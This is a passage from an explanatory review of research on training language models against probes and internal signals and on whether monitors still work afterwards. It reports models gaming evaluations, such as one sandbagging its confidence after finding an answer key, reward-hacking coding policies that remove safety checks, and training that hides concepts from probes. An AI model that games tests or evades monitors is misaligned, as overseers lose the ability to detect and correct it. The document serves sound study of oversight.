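The penalty also worked on OLMo 2 13B and Olmo 3 32B. The best values of λ were all between 0.1 and 1, so tuning λ for a larger model required only a short search. The result for the 32B model is less certain, because DPO without the penalty had made it only slightly more sycophantic.

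The team also traced where the penalty had changed the model. Copying five neighbouring layers from the penalized model into the ordinary DPO model achieved about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy, and average benchmark accuracy stayed within 0.6 points. The layers leading up to the penalty were the ones that mattered, and copying single layers after it had no effect.

This result calls for caution because other reliance measures, including shuffle and noise, did no better than filtering, although the choice of measure had hardly mattered on bird images with a frozen encoder. Fel and colleagues had no theory that predicted which measure would succeed, so a developer working on a different behaviour might have to try several.

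The test is also narrow because both the direction and the evaluation use challenges to multiple-choice answers. The penalty may not affect flattery, which earlier work cited by Blank and colleagues places along a separate direction. The SFT model is also not an especially high standard. Blank and colleagues found that, even before DPO, it gave in 97.5% of the time when the challenge named a specific wrong option.

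### Why reweighting the pairs was not enough

Fel and colleagues suspect that filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting need some visible trace of the behaviour in the data to work on, while steering and the gradient-times-input penalty change the direction of the update itself. They did not test this explanation, but the DPO loss supports it for two of the methods. With reward shaping, the gradient for one pair is

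−β σ(−β(c − r) − λΔ) ∇(c − r)

where Δ is now the difference in concept score between the chosen and rejected responses. The score is a fixed number, so it affects only the factor in front of ∇(c − r), which is always negative. Reward shaping therefore makes a pair count for more or less, but cannot change what the pair teaches. Filtering does the same in a cruder way by setting some pairs' weight to zero, and a lower learning rate shrinks every update alike.

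Suppose each pair moves the model 10 units toward better answers and 1 unit toward giving in. Halving the weights reduces these to 5 and 0.5, so the ratio is still 10 to 1. Weighting pairs differently doesn't change the ratio either, because it is the same for every pair. Real pairs must vary somewhat, but the failed attempts at selection suggest that current detectors can't find the variation.

A reliance penalty adds its own gradient, which can oppose the 1 unit while leaving most of the 10. Preventative steering changes the activations for every pair, so it also changes ∇(c − r).

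Inoculation prompting also changes ∇(c − r), because the model processes each response after the prompt. It must therefore have failed for another reason. To explain away the trait, the prompt would have to make the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. Logit-linear selection ranks pairs by this shift, and the pairs it ranked highest in Dolci were no more harmful than random ones. This suggests that a prompt may not capture whatever separates the two teachers' responses.

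### What decides between entry points

The most important factor seems to be whether single examples show the behaviour, as they do with refusals and formatting. If they do, a detector gives different pairs different scores, so methods that use those scores can treat the pairs differently. Filtering is then enough to stop a model from learning the behaviour, and reward shaping is better for pushing the model toward the opposite behaviour.

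When the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset, better detection won't help much. A developer can check for this by training on random subsets of different sizes and on subsets that a detector ranks highly. If only subset size affects the result, as with Olmo 3's sycophancy, the developer can either change how the responses are produced or change the gradient through steering or a reliance penalty.

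Entanglement with wanted traits is a separate problem that can affect both visible and hidden behaviours. None of the methods in the formatting experiment solved it. Using sparse features as a narrower signal helped, but the effect was weaker. For the prompt-specific behaviours, a developer might do better to write new pairs that separate the two concepts, such as physics answers that correct the user politely, than to keep tuning an intervention on the old pairs. This suggestion follows from the diagnosis by Bhalla and colleagues, but they did not try it.

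Bhalla and colleagues found reward shaping the most dependable method for refusals and one of the best for formatting, while Fel and colleagues found it no better than a lower learning rate. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from comparing different behaviours. On sycophancy, neither team gained much from reward shaping. It returned the Llama model to roughly its SFT level, which DPO had barely changed, and it made Olmo 3 less sycophantic only by losing some of what DPO had taught. Weaker training can't explain its success on refusals, because the SFT model also refused too many harmless requests and the shaped models did not.

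The two teams' results on steering still conflict. Bhalla and colleagues ranked it below reward shaping and argued that forcing a change through one layer is risky because training can work around it. But Fel and colleagues got their two best results on sycophancy from methods that act at one layer. Bhalla and colleagues also concluded from the sycophancy tests that a concept with too little signal in the data is hard to change with any of their methods, including steering. That conclusion now looks too broad, although DPO had made their Llama model only slightly more sycophantic, so there was hardly anything to prevent. Neither team has tried the reliance penalty on formatting or refusals, where reward shaping works well, so it is unknown whether the penalty would beat reward shaping there too.

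## Measurements of the signal after training has used it

The reliance penalty kept Olmo 3's sycophancy near its SFT level by training the model against the same direction that a developer might later use to check for sycophancy. If the developer then finds none, the model may have stopped giving in to users, or its activations may have changed so that the direction no longer detects sycophancy. To find out which happened, researchers test the direction on the trained model, using texts they have already labelled.

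### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a concept is "still monitorable" depends on which monitor is used. Fel and colleagues define five levels by how much of the original detector a developer has to replace.

| Level | Detector | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe | Direction, type of probe, layer and model |
| 2 | A refitted linear probe | Type of probe, layer and model |
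| 3 | A new nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network | Layer and model |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | Model |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | Nothing |

If the original probe fails but a refitted linear probe works, the concept can still be read linearly from that layer. If refitted linear and nonlinear probes both fail, the concept may be gone from the layer, although another layer might still contain it. A separate model's ability to recognise harmful text doesn't show whether the trained model's own activations still reveal the harm.

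Refitting is also harder in practice than in these experiments. It takes labelled examples of the behaviour, and a developer has to suspect that the old probe has failed. Labels are easy to get for opening a forbidden file and much harder for deception.

### Readings in language models

In the Countdown experiment, every penalty based on a real concept direction stopped the policy from peeking at the forbidden file, so the policy's behaviour didn't show how training had affected the probe. Fel and colleagues therefore took a checkpoint every ten updates and ran each one on the same held-out transcripts, which the base model had written. Because the text was fixed, any change in the probe's scores came from the activations.

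The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on prohibited and permitted actions, so guessing gives 0.5. The original probe started at 0.98 and fell to 0.57 by update 150 with an attached score. In the other variants, including the frozen reader, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint, even with the attached score.

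Balanced accuracy depends on the probe's threshold. If training lowered every score below that threshold, the original probe would classify every action as permitted and its balanced accuracy would fall to 0.5, even if it still ranked prohibited actions above permitted ones. Part of the drop to 0.57 could therefore come from a shift in scores that a new threshold would correct.

The harmfulness results don't have this problem because they use AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The original probe's AUROC was 0.87 on 1,000 held-out answers before training. After 50 updates with gradients flowing through a probe, it fell to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not the researchers refitted the training probe during those updates. A new linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. When the same probe supplied a detached reward instead, the original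 probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86.

Fel and colleagues also ran a control that changed only the gradient path. They started with a loss that penalized harmful output as scored by a frozen reader, then added an attached penalty on the policy's own activations. This lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama. They ran each setting only once, but the results agree across both models and with the Countdown results.

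Longer training with the attached score made the original probe worse. After 400 updates on Mistral, its AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Switching to a probe at another layer would not have solved the problem, because the gradient from the penalty at layer 19 also changed the layers below. Probes fitted before training lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward, but refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers.

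The training loss was misleading in this run too, because the penalty excluded any token whose activation was more than twice the usual length. Attached training made activations longer and eventually pushed tokens past this limit, so a low loss could mean that the penalty no longer applied to them.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* supports the finding about refitted probes. After training against continuously updated probes, new linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two models before training. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. The result held even when the training probes were nonlinear, so training had not moved either concept into a form that only a nonlinear probe could read. These figures are from each model's best layer, so some other layers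 may have become harder to read.

For sycophancy, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931 during training with the reliance penalty, while a refitted linear probe's stayed at 1.0. The refitted probe may have scored perfectly by learning the wording of the test replies, which Fel and colleagues built from a few fixed templates, such as an apology for a mistake or a statement that the model stood by its answer. The probe's training examples used the same templates. The original direction came from the model's own replies, so its small decline is more informative than the probe's perfect score.

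All these tests use text that the trained policy did not write. They can show whether the activations for familiar harmful text have changed, but not whether the policy has learned to write a new kind of harmful text that the probe never detected. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, the policy first found forms of cheating that the probe already missed.

### Drift without a probe in training

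A probe can also stop working when training never uses it. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) trained models on a coding task where hard-coding the answer to a visible test earned the most reward. Without any probe penalty, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe fitted to examples from the task still detected hard-coding perfectly. The share of responses that described hard-coding as acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%, which suggests that the models had come to represent it as honest.

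Adding a probe penalty to the reward did not increase this drift. Keeping a probe out of training therefore does not guarantee that it will still work after training. A fair test of a penalty also needs a comparison run without one. In the harmfulness experiments, the original probe stayed at 0.87 in the comparison run, so ordinary drift cannot explain the large drop with attached scores.

### When the direction turns but the probe still works

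Fel and colleagues recomputed the difference of means for harmfulness during training. Its direction changed by up to 62 degrees in Mistral and 58 degrees in Llama when gradients passed through the probe. But it also changed by about 50 degrees in Mistral when a frozen reader supplied the reward, and in that case the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84.

A probe can still work after training changes how the model represents harmful text, because it needs only part of the difference between the activations for harmful and safe text. Suppose that before training, harmful text adds (1, 0) to an activation, and the probe uses only the first number. After training, harmful text adds (1, 1.2). The direction of this addition has turned by about 50 degrees, but the first number still rises by 1. If other factors don't make the first number vary more than before, the probe works as well as it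 did.

If harmful text instead added (0.3, 0.36), the angle would again be 50 degrees, but the gap in the probe's score would shrink to 0.3 and the probe would make more mistakes. A developer therefore can't judge a probe by how far the direction has turned, and has to test it on labelled examples.

### How a concept can move

*The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains re-encoding with a model that represents cats along the direction (0.8, 0, 0.35). If training penalizes that direction while the concept of cats still helps the model predict text, the weights can change so that another direction represents cats. This lowers the penalty even though the model still uses the concept.

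In Fel and colleagues' bird experiment, the background direction barely moved without a penalty. When they penalized reliance on a fixed direction, the readout stopped depending on it, but the encoder began to represent the background along a different one. A refitted linear probe can still detect a concept that has moved in this way.

Recomputing the direction helps because the penalty then applies to the direction that currently encodes the concept. Each time the direction was recomputed in the bird experiment, the model's dependence on the background dropped sharply, as did the distance between the average activations for land and water. How fast both grow back before the next recomputation depends on the learning rate and on how much using the concept would still reduce the task loss. Updating the penalty temporarily lowers accuracy, so encoding the concept again would reduce the task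 loss more. Regrowth then slows as the model learns other ways to do the task.

### How a concept can vanish from a layer

Training can also satisfy a penalty by making the layer stop encoding the concept. In the bird experiment, this happened when the penalty was applied to gradient-times-input at the last layer, which the encoder can lower by shrinking the amount of the concept in the activation. With regular updates to the direction, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each class of bird, and both the original probe and a new nonlinear probe failed. The plain gradient penalty left the original probe's AUROC near 1.0.

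To test the explanation, Fel and colleagues multiplied the gradient that flows through this amount by a factor between 0 and 1. The background stayed readable at low values, including 0, which blocks the gradient entirely. Above a critical value, the original probe failed abruptly, and stronger penalties lowered that critical value.

Erasing a concept from a model can be harmful even if nobody needs that concept for monitoring. *The Story So Far* describes a test in which Anthropic suppressed features for security risks and unsafe code in its model Claude Mythos. The model became more aggressive, apparently because it had used those features to recognise actions it should avoid. The test changed a finished model, but a training penalty that erased the same features could have a similar effect.

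### How a concept can become nonlinear

A linear probe can fail even when the layer contains all the information needed to identify the background. Suppose b is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, c is +1 for a bright picture and −1 for a dark one, and the layer holds two numbers, c and cb. The water pictures lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the land pictures at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no straight line separates them. If bright and dark pictures are equally common for each background, both numbers also average zero for water and for land.

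The next layer can still recover the background, since

(|c + cb| − |c − cb|)/2 = b

and two ReLU units can compute each absolute value. A nonlinear probe can do the same.

Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied LEACE, a method that makes the average activations with and without a concept equal, at an intermediate layer of the bird model. AUROC fell to 0.44 for the original direction and 0.59 for a refitted linear probe, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The activations for land and water had the same average but still varied around it in different directions. Linear detectors worked again within two layers. With the reliance penalties at this layer, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above.

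The harmfulness runs showed no clear sign of such a code. A nonlinear probe outperformed a refitted linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, and the gap was about the same in the run without a harm penalty.

### What the linear model proves

Fel and colleagues studied why a concept returns after removal by analysing a model simple enough to solve. It receives several wanted features and one unwanted feature u. An encoder with weights W turns the input into an activation, a fixed projection P removes the direction that held u when the intervention began, and a readout with weights w makes the prediction.

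Let Wᵤ be the column of W that sets how u changes the activation, and let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For squared error, δ is the prediction minus the right answer. Under gradient descent with very small steps, they prove that

dWᵤ/dt = −(Pw) E[δu]

The first factor, Pw, is the part of the readout that the projection leaves intact. It isn't zero, because the model needs it for the wanted features. The second factor is the average of the error times u. If u helped with the task, removing it leaves errors that still correlate with u, so this average isn't zero either.

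Neither factor depends on how much of u the model has already re-encoded, so the model starts re-encoding u at the first update, even after a perfect removal. The old encoding of u gets no gradient and stays unchanged, while a new one grows along Pw, the direction the readout already uses for the wanted features.

For example, suppose u is independent of the other features and should have a weight of 2 in the best prediction. If the squared length of Pw is 1 and the step size is 0.01, the first update restores 0.01 × 1 × 2 = 0.02 of that weight, and training to convergence restores all of it.

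Stopping fine-tuning earlier can help if u is correlated with the wanted features, because the model at first compensates for losing u partly by relying more on those features. In a simplified version of the equations with a correlation of 0.95, stopping when this extra reliance peaks leaves 2.1% of the error that the removal added, with u back at 53% of its original weight. If u were uncorrelated with the other features, reducing the error this much would restore 86% of the weight. Short fine-tuning runs therefore suit this kind of removal better than long ones.

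The proof also shows that if the model can do the task as well without u, training doesn't push it to rebuild u, because the errors don't correlate with u and E[δu] is zero. The theorem covers a linear network with exact removal, which corresponds to a very strong penalty. It explains the movement in the bird experiment but can't predict how fast a large language model would rebuild a concept.

### Recomputing the direction too often

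Updating the projection every 20 steps or less often did not solve the problem in Fel and colleagues' test on a small network with ReLU units above and below the projection. The model rebuilt a linear encoding of u between updates, and a linear probe could predict most of the variation in u (R² of 0.90 to 0.93). Removing the rebuilt direction cut accuracy to about 0.50, below the 0.652 that a model could reach without u, because that direction now also carried some of the wanted features.

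With updates every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe could recover almost none of u from the activations (R² of at most 0.014), but a small neural network could recover it with an R² of 0.99. Accuracy right after a new removal was still 0.80, close to the best possible 0.806, so the model was still using u. The model had strengthened a nonlinear code for u, and the layers above had learned to use it.

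That comparison used one run per interval. In a separate set of five runs, updating every 20 steps also led to a nonlinear code, so neither 10 nor 20 steps is a general limit. A better check is to apply a new removal and see whether accuracy stays above what the model could achieve without the concept. That works in a toy problem, where the best accuracy without u is known, but a developer training a language model would have to estimate that accuracy.

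### Keeping internal signals for testing

These results bear on an older argument about whether developers should train on internal signals at all. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts would partly produce bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training with interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He would train only on a model's final output and reserve the tools for detecting when it misbehaves. The reasoning is the same as for keeping exam questions out of a course, since students who practise on the exact questions can get good marks without knowing the subject.

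*The Story So Far* gives an example of what such a reserved test can reveal. During one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Mythos came across the answer key. A tool that translates activations into words indicated that the model had chosen to give the right answer with low confidence, because high confidence would look suspicious. The answer alone would have looked honest and uncertain. Training the model to avoid such readings might have removed the warning without changing the behaviour.

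In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for studying such training. All training optimizes an imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow measures based on outputs but forbid those based on activations. Some goals may also be easier to specify in terms of a model's internals, such as the goal that it not behave well only because it knows someone is watching.

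Nanda also argues that gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution. If the model can do the task well without the unwanted concept, an intervention only has to make using the concept a worse option than the alternative. The intervention has to withstand the full pressure of training when the concept is the only way to do well. The linear model makes this point precise, since the pressure to rebuild a feature disappears when the task no longer needs it.

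A commenter on Nanda's essay objected that developers need a way to check a model after training it. If they train on outputs, they can still inspect its written reasoning and then its activations, but if they train on activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, they have nothing deeper to inspect. Nanda replied that developers can use many tools on activations, and that a nonlinear probe or a probe for another concept might still work when one linear probe fails.

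A literature review from July 2026 takes a position between these two and would allow training on internal signals as long as developers reserve measures that don't fail together with the one they train on. Keeping a second probe may not be enough to meet this condition. In the harmfulness runs, an attached penalty at layer 19 also damaged original probes at many other layers, so a reserved probe at one of those layers would have failed too, even though it would have seemed independent.

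The review considers training against a monitor of the model's written reasoning riskier than training against a probe. If the relevant computation moves from the text into the activations, a new text monitor can't detect it, whereas developers can fit new probes after training.

How much this matters today depends partly on how soon frontier companies might adopt the methods and who bears the burden of proof. Nanda thought companies would change their training systems only for large gains, because the changes would be so troublesome. A commenter estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take at most a few days. The critic expected companies to use any effective method until someone showed that it hid bad behaviour, and thought they should instead wait until someone showed that it did not. Nanda answered that outside researchers could easily run such tests, but would also have to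 show that the damaged tool had been useful.

In separate studies, models learned to avoid internal monitors when researchers rewarded or trained them to do so. Concealment is therefore a real possibility, but these studies don't show how often it would arise when the reward also favours honest solutions.

### A reward that cannot reshape its reader

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, agrees with most of the criticism. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) calls the straightforward version of this training for language models almost certainly a very bad idea, unless interpretability becomes robust enough to detect every bad thought. But Byrnes thinks that human brains use a safer version. People can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward must depend on something inside its learned model of the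 world.

In Byrnes's account, this works because people learn beliefs and desires separately. The reward is computed from a person's beliefs but directly updates only their desires, so it can't directly make the beliefs unreadable. Language models have no such division, and although a commenter suggested creating one with gradient routing, nobody knows whether suitable weights exist.

A frozen reader provides part of the same separation, because the reward updates the policy but not the network that computes the score. This may explain why the original probes held up better with a frozen reader than with attached scores. A frozen reader still has the weakness that Byrnes acknowledges. If the model happens to find a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the detector, the reward will make that plan more common. The long moralizing answers in the harmfulness experiment are a harmless-looking example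 of a policy finding text that a frozen reader scores well.

### The argument over refitting during training

Nanda is more worried about probes that developers retrain regularly, for example every 100 steps, than about a fixed probe. If training makes a fixed probe unreliable, a new probe will probably still work. Repeatedly finding the concept with a new probe and penalizing it pushes the model toward representing the concept in a way that no probe can read. Nanda also expected regular retraining to make the method more effective, so a fixed probe might be safer but less effective.

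Libon and colleagues found that updated probes reduced harmfulness much further than fixed ones, which confirms the second expectation. But they did not find the feared damage, since new linear probes worked about as well as before.

In the small ReLU network, the linear encoding came back after each early update, but with frequent updates the nonlinear code eventually replaced it. This is a counterexample to one commenter's argument that if a concept has so far moved only to other linear directions, it will probably do so again, and another refit should be no riskier than the last. The language model runs lasted between 50 and 1,000 updates, so a longer run might still show a similar change.

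Another commenter expected reinforcement learning to do broader damage than gradients through a probe, because the policy would learn to avoid many probes at once. In the Countdown and harmfulness runs, the detached rewards did less damage to the original probe, and refitted probes could still detect the concept. Detached rewards from a frozen reader also don't require refitting the training probe.

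### Goodfire's commercial interest

Goodfire produced most of these measurements, and it benefits if readers conclude that developers can train on internal signals and repair the monitors afterwards. In the discussion of Nanda's essay, a critic feared that Goodfire planned to sell such methods to frontier AI companies, and doubted that its investors could otherwise expect the profits they seemed to need, which were more than $1.2 billion.

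Nanda thought this would be a poor business because there were only about five possible customers, and they could rediscover the methods for perhaps $25 million or less. Companies that adapt open models looked like a better market. After talking to people at Goodfire, Nanda was fairly sure that selling to frontier companies was not its main plan. In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and demonstrated it by reproducing RLFR. Training on internal signals is therefore part of what Goodfire offers.

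The Goodfire paper reports some results that count against its methods, including that the original monitor stopped working with some of the most accurate image penalties. Libon and colleagues independently found that refitted linear probes still work, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that a detached penalty added no drift beyond that of ordinary reinforcement learning. But the direct comparison of attached and detached scores comes from only a few runs, all by Goodfire. An outside group could repeat it on a longer run, with reserved monitors that Goodfire did not choose.

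## Observations across checkpoints and in production

Much of this dispute doesn't apply when developers only monitor a signal, because no gradient flows through the probe and the policy gets no reward for a low reading. But Taufeeque and colleagues found in their coding experiments that reinforcement learning can make an old probe unreliable even without a probe penalty. A change in the probe's readings can therefore mean that the model behaves differently or that the probe no longer works.

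### A routine for each checkpoint

Before the run starts, the developer chooses a fixed set of prompts and a fixed set of existing responses labelled for the concept. Every checkpoint writes new responses to the prompts, so the developer can see how behaviour is changing. To check whether the detector still works, the developer also has every checkpoint read the labelled responses without writing new ones.

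The prompts should resemble real use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes removing identifying details from real conversations and having different models continue them from the same point. When the task involves tools, another language model simulates their output, but inconsistencies in that output can still show the model that it is being tested. Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. OpenAI found that models prone to metagaming, or reasoning about how a task will be evaluated, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests.

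At each checkpoint, the developer records the concept scores of the new responses and the average activity of every sparse feature. The probe covers only concepts chosen in advance, but the features may reveal others. The choice of direction also matters for monitoring. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) tested directions learned through fine-tuning and found that they changed behaviour effectively but detected the corresponding concepts only slightly better than random directions did.

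The readings also need a baseline. Comparing them with the starting checkpoint shows the total change, but many features change in any training run. If each of 16,000 features crosses its threshold by chance once in 1,000 checks, there will be about 16 false alarms at every checkpoint. A run on similar data without the suspected cause is a better baseline, and repeated runs show how much the readings vary by chance.

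When a feature stands out, the developer reads the texts that activate it most, then tests the model for the behaviour they suggest.

### A change in behaviour and a failing probe

Suppose a probe flags 90% of flattering responses and 5% of all others. If a share p of the responses is flattering, the share f that the probe flags is

f = 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p)

so p = (f − 0.05)/0.85. At an early checkpoint, the probe flags 13.5% of the new responses, which gives p = 10%. At a later one, it flags 30.5%, which gives p = 30%. On the labelled responses, its rates are still 90% and 5%, so the model has become more flattering.

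At a third checkpoint, the model is as flattering as before, but the probe misses more of the flattery. It flags 15.5% of the new responses. On the labelled set, it now flags only 40% of the flattering responses and still flags 5% of the others, so p = (0.155 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05) = 30%. Using the old rate would give p = 12% and wrongly suggest a large improvement.

The correction assumes that the probe works as well on the model's current responses as on the labelled ones, so someone should also label a sample of the current responses.

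The combination of readings suggests what to do next:

| Concept score on new responses | Probe on labelled responses | Behavioural test | Reasonable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Still accurate | Worse | Pause, then trace the data or roll back |
| Rises | Still accurate | No change | Continue, with more and harder tests |
| Falls | Less accurate | No change | Refit the probe and rescore the checkpoints |
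| No change | Still accurate | Worse | Build a new detector from the new examples |

Rolling back helps only if the developer also changes whatever caused the problem, since the same data and reward will probably produce it again.

### Finding behaviours without naming them first

Xiao and Aranguri also looked for behaviours without specifying them in advance. They compared OLMo 2 7B's answers before and after DPO on random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations. As in their retraining experiments, they represented each change in the answers as a vector of differences in average activation. They did the same for each training pair in a random sample.

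They then computed the cosine similarity between every prompt's vector and every training pair's vector, which gives a grid. They sorted the grid with Ward's method, which starts with every row in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least variation. A block of high values means that the answers to a group of prompts changed in the direction that a group of training pairs favours.

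One group reflected changes in formatting and another reflected longer greetings. Two groups contained harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. The training pairs preferred compliance in one of these two groups but refusal in the other, where they should have taught the model to keep refusing.

All the activations came from the SFT checkpoint, including those for the answers written after DPO, so the differences reflect the text of the answers and not a change in how the model represents text. This avoids the problem of a failing probe, but the method can't detect changes in the model that don't affect its answers.

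Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that grouping alone would have revealed the behaviour they had traced, in which a formatting instruction makes the model comply. The harmful groups mixed prompts containing this instruction with ordinary harmful requests, so someone would still have had to notice the instruction's role. A random sample of prompts can also miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour affects one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no example.

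### Persona features and early warning

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether internal features can reveal a problem that behavioural tests miss in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations. They fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code or bad advice, then used 44 test prompts to measure how much each feature's average activity had increased. Comparing two versions of a model in this way is called model diffing.

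They took 1,000 candidates from the features that increased most and added each one's direction to the original model's activations. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving the model coherent. Subtracting these directions from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this result is less impressive because the researchers had selected the feature using some of the same models.

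They then fine-tuned separate copies on 6,000 examples each, varying the share of bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, even though the misalignment score was still 0%.

So the feature responded to a smaller share of bad data than the behavioural test did. These results come from finished models trained on different mixtures, so they don't show whether the feature rises earlier within a training run. The models trained on 5% bad data still scored 0% on the behavioural test at the end of training. Judging by this test, a developer who treated the feature as a forecast of broad misalignment in those runs would have raised a false alarm.

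Still, a feature might well be a more sensitive measure. If a developer samples 1,000 answers and finds none misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n for n answers). A feature has a graded value on every answer, so a small average shift may be detectable long before the first openly misaligned answer appears.

A second experiment gives better evidence that such a shift can matter. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on unit tests, and trained a comparison model on answers that did not. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating model, though less so than in the models trained on bad advice. Other tests then showed that the cheating model was more likely to:

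- answer confidently when a question required tools it did not have
- remove safety checks while optimising for something else
- invent facts about events after its training data ended

In this case, the feature pointed to a real problem that the main test had missed.

The original search depended on prompts already known to elicit misalignment. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person reading descriptions of those 100 features might have become suspicious, but researchers still need a test for a behaviour to confirm that a feature causes it. Wang and colleagues also note that their case was fairly easy because the problem was known, the grader was reliable and the fine-tuning was short.

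*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar changes in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Wang and colleagues had ranked features only by increases, so a monitor built the same way would not detect this weakening. Steering with single features raised aligned models' misalignment rates to as much as 62% and brought misaligned models nearly back to their original rates.

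A developer who finds such a shift may not have to abandon the run. When Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o for 35 more steps on secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. Some other misaligned behaviours did not fully return to their original levels within 180 steps, so the developer would have to repeat the wider tests after the extra training.

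### Following features through pretraining

Wang and colleagues could use a single autoencoder because brief fine-tuning leaves most of a model's activations similar. Activations change much more over a whole pretraining run, and autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint produce feature lists that don't match. A crosscoder instead learns one feature list for several checkpoints at once.

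For a given token, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the activations at three checkpoints. The crosscoder computes one shared list of feature activities, f, and uses it to rebuild all three activations:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + E₃x₃ + b)

x̂ₖ = Dₖf + bₖ

E and D are learned matrices, and b and bₖ are offsets. Each feature has one activity but a separate direction for each checkpoint. The length of that direction measures how strongly the feature contributes at that checkpoint. If a feature's direction has length 0.5 at an early checkpoint and 1.5 at a later one, the later checkpoint's share of the total length is 1.5/(0.5 + 1.5) = 0.75.

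Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. To find which features help a model match a verb to its subject, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if each feature's activity were set to zero. They divided the size of a feature's effect at each checkpoint by the total over all checkpoints. For example, effects of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02 at three checkpoints would give shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

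In Pythia, a feature for plural nouns such as "students" and "bloggers" had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for the word piece "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at the same checkpoints, so it mattered early and late but hardly at all in between. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed this drop.

Readers need the raw effects to interpret the shares. A feature with a negligible effect at one checkpoint and none at the others gets a share of 1. Bayazit and colleagues reduce this problem by selecting the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. The calculation also ignores the sign of an effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another can look equally important at both.

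Internal change alone is a poor reason to raise an alarm. OLMo's accuracy on these grammar tests mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing through 3 trillion. An alarm that responded to any change would have gone off for most of the run. The continued change also suggests that developers should recheck probes even when test scores are stable.

Crosscoders are also easier to use after a training run than during it, because a crosscoder covers only the checkpoints it was trained on and has to be retrained to include a new one. Bayazit and colleagues studied grammar in small models, and following an unwanted trait through a large model's training may be harder.

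### Monitoring at AI companies

Some companies use probes to monitor finished models for misuse. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes screen traffic and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes use all layers and both the user's message and the model's answer to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes use one middle layer and only the user's input to detect requests related to cyberattacks. In the Google DeepMind tests, existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method. These systems are designed to catch users with bad intentions, not changes in the model's own tendencies.

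OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-layer system for detecting the model's own misbehaviour. The first layer is a set of activation probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI set the probes to catch as many possible problems as they can, accepting false alarms as a result. When a probe flags an agent, a language model reviews that agent's conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the language model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent examines the case in more detail.

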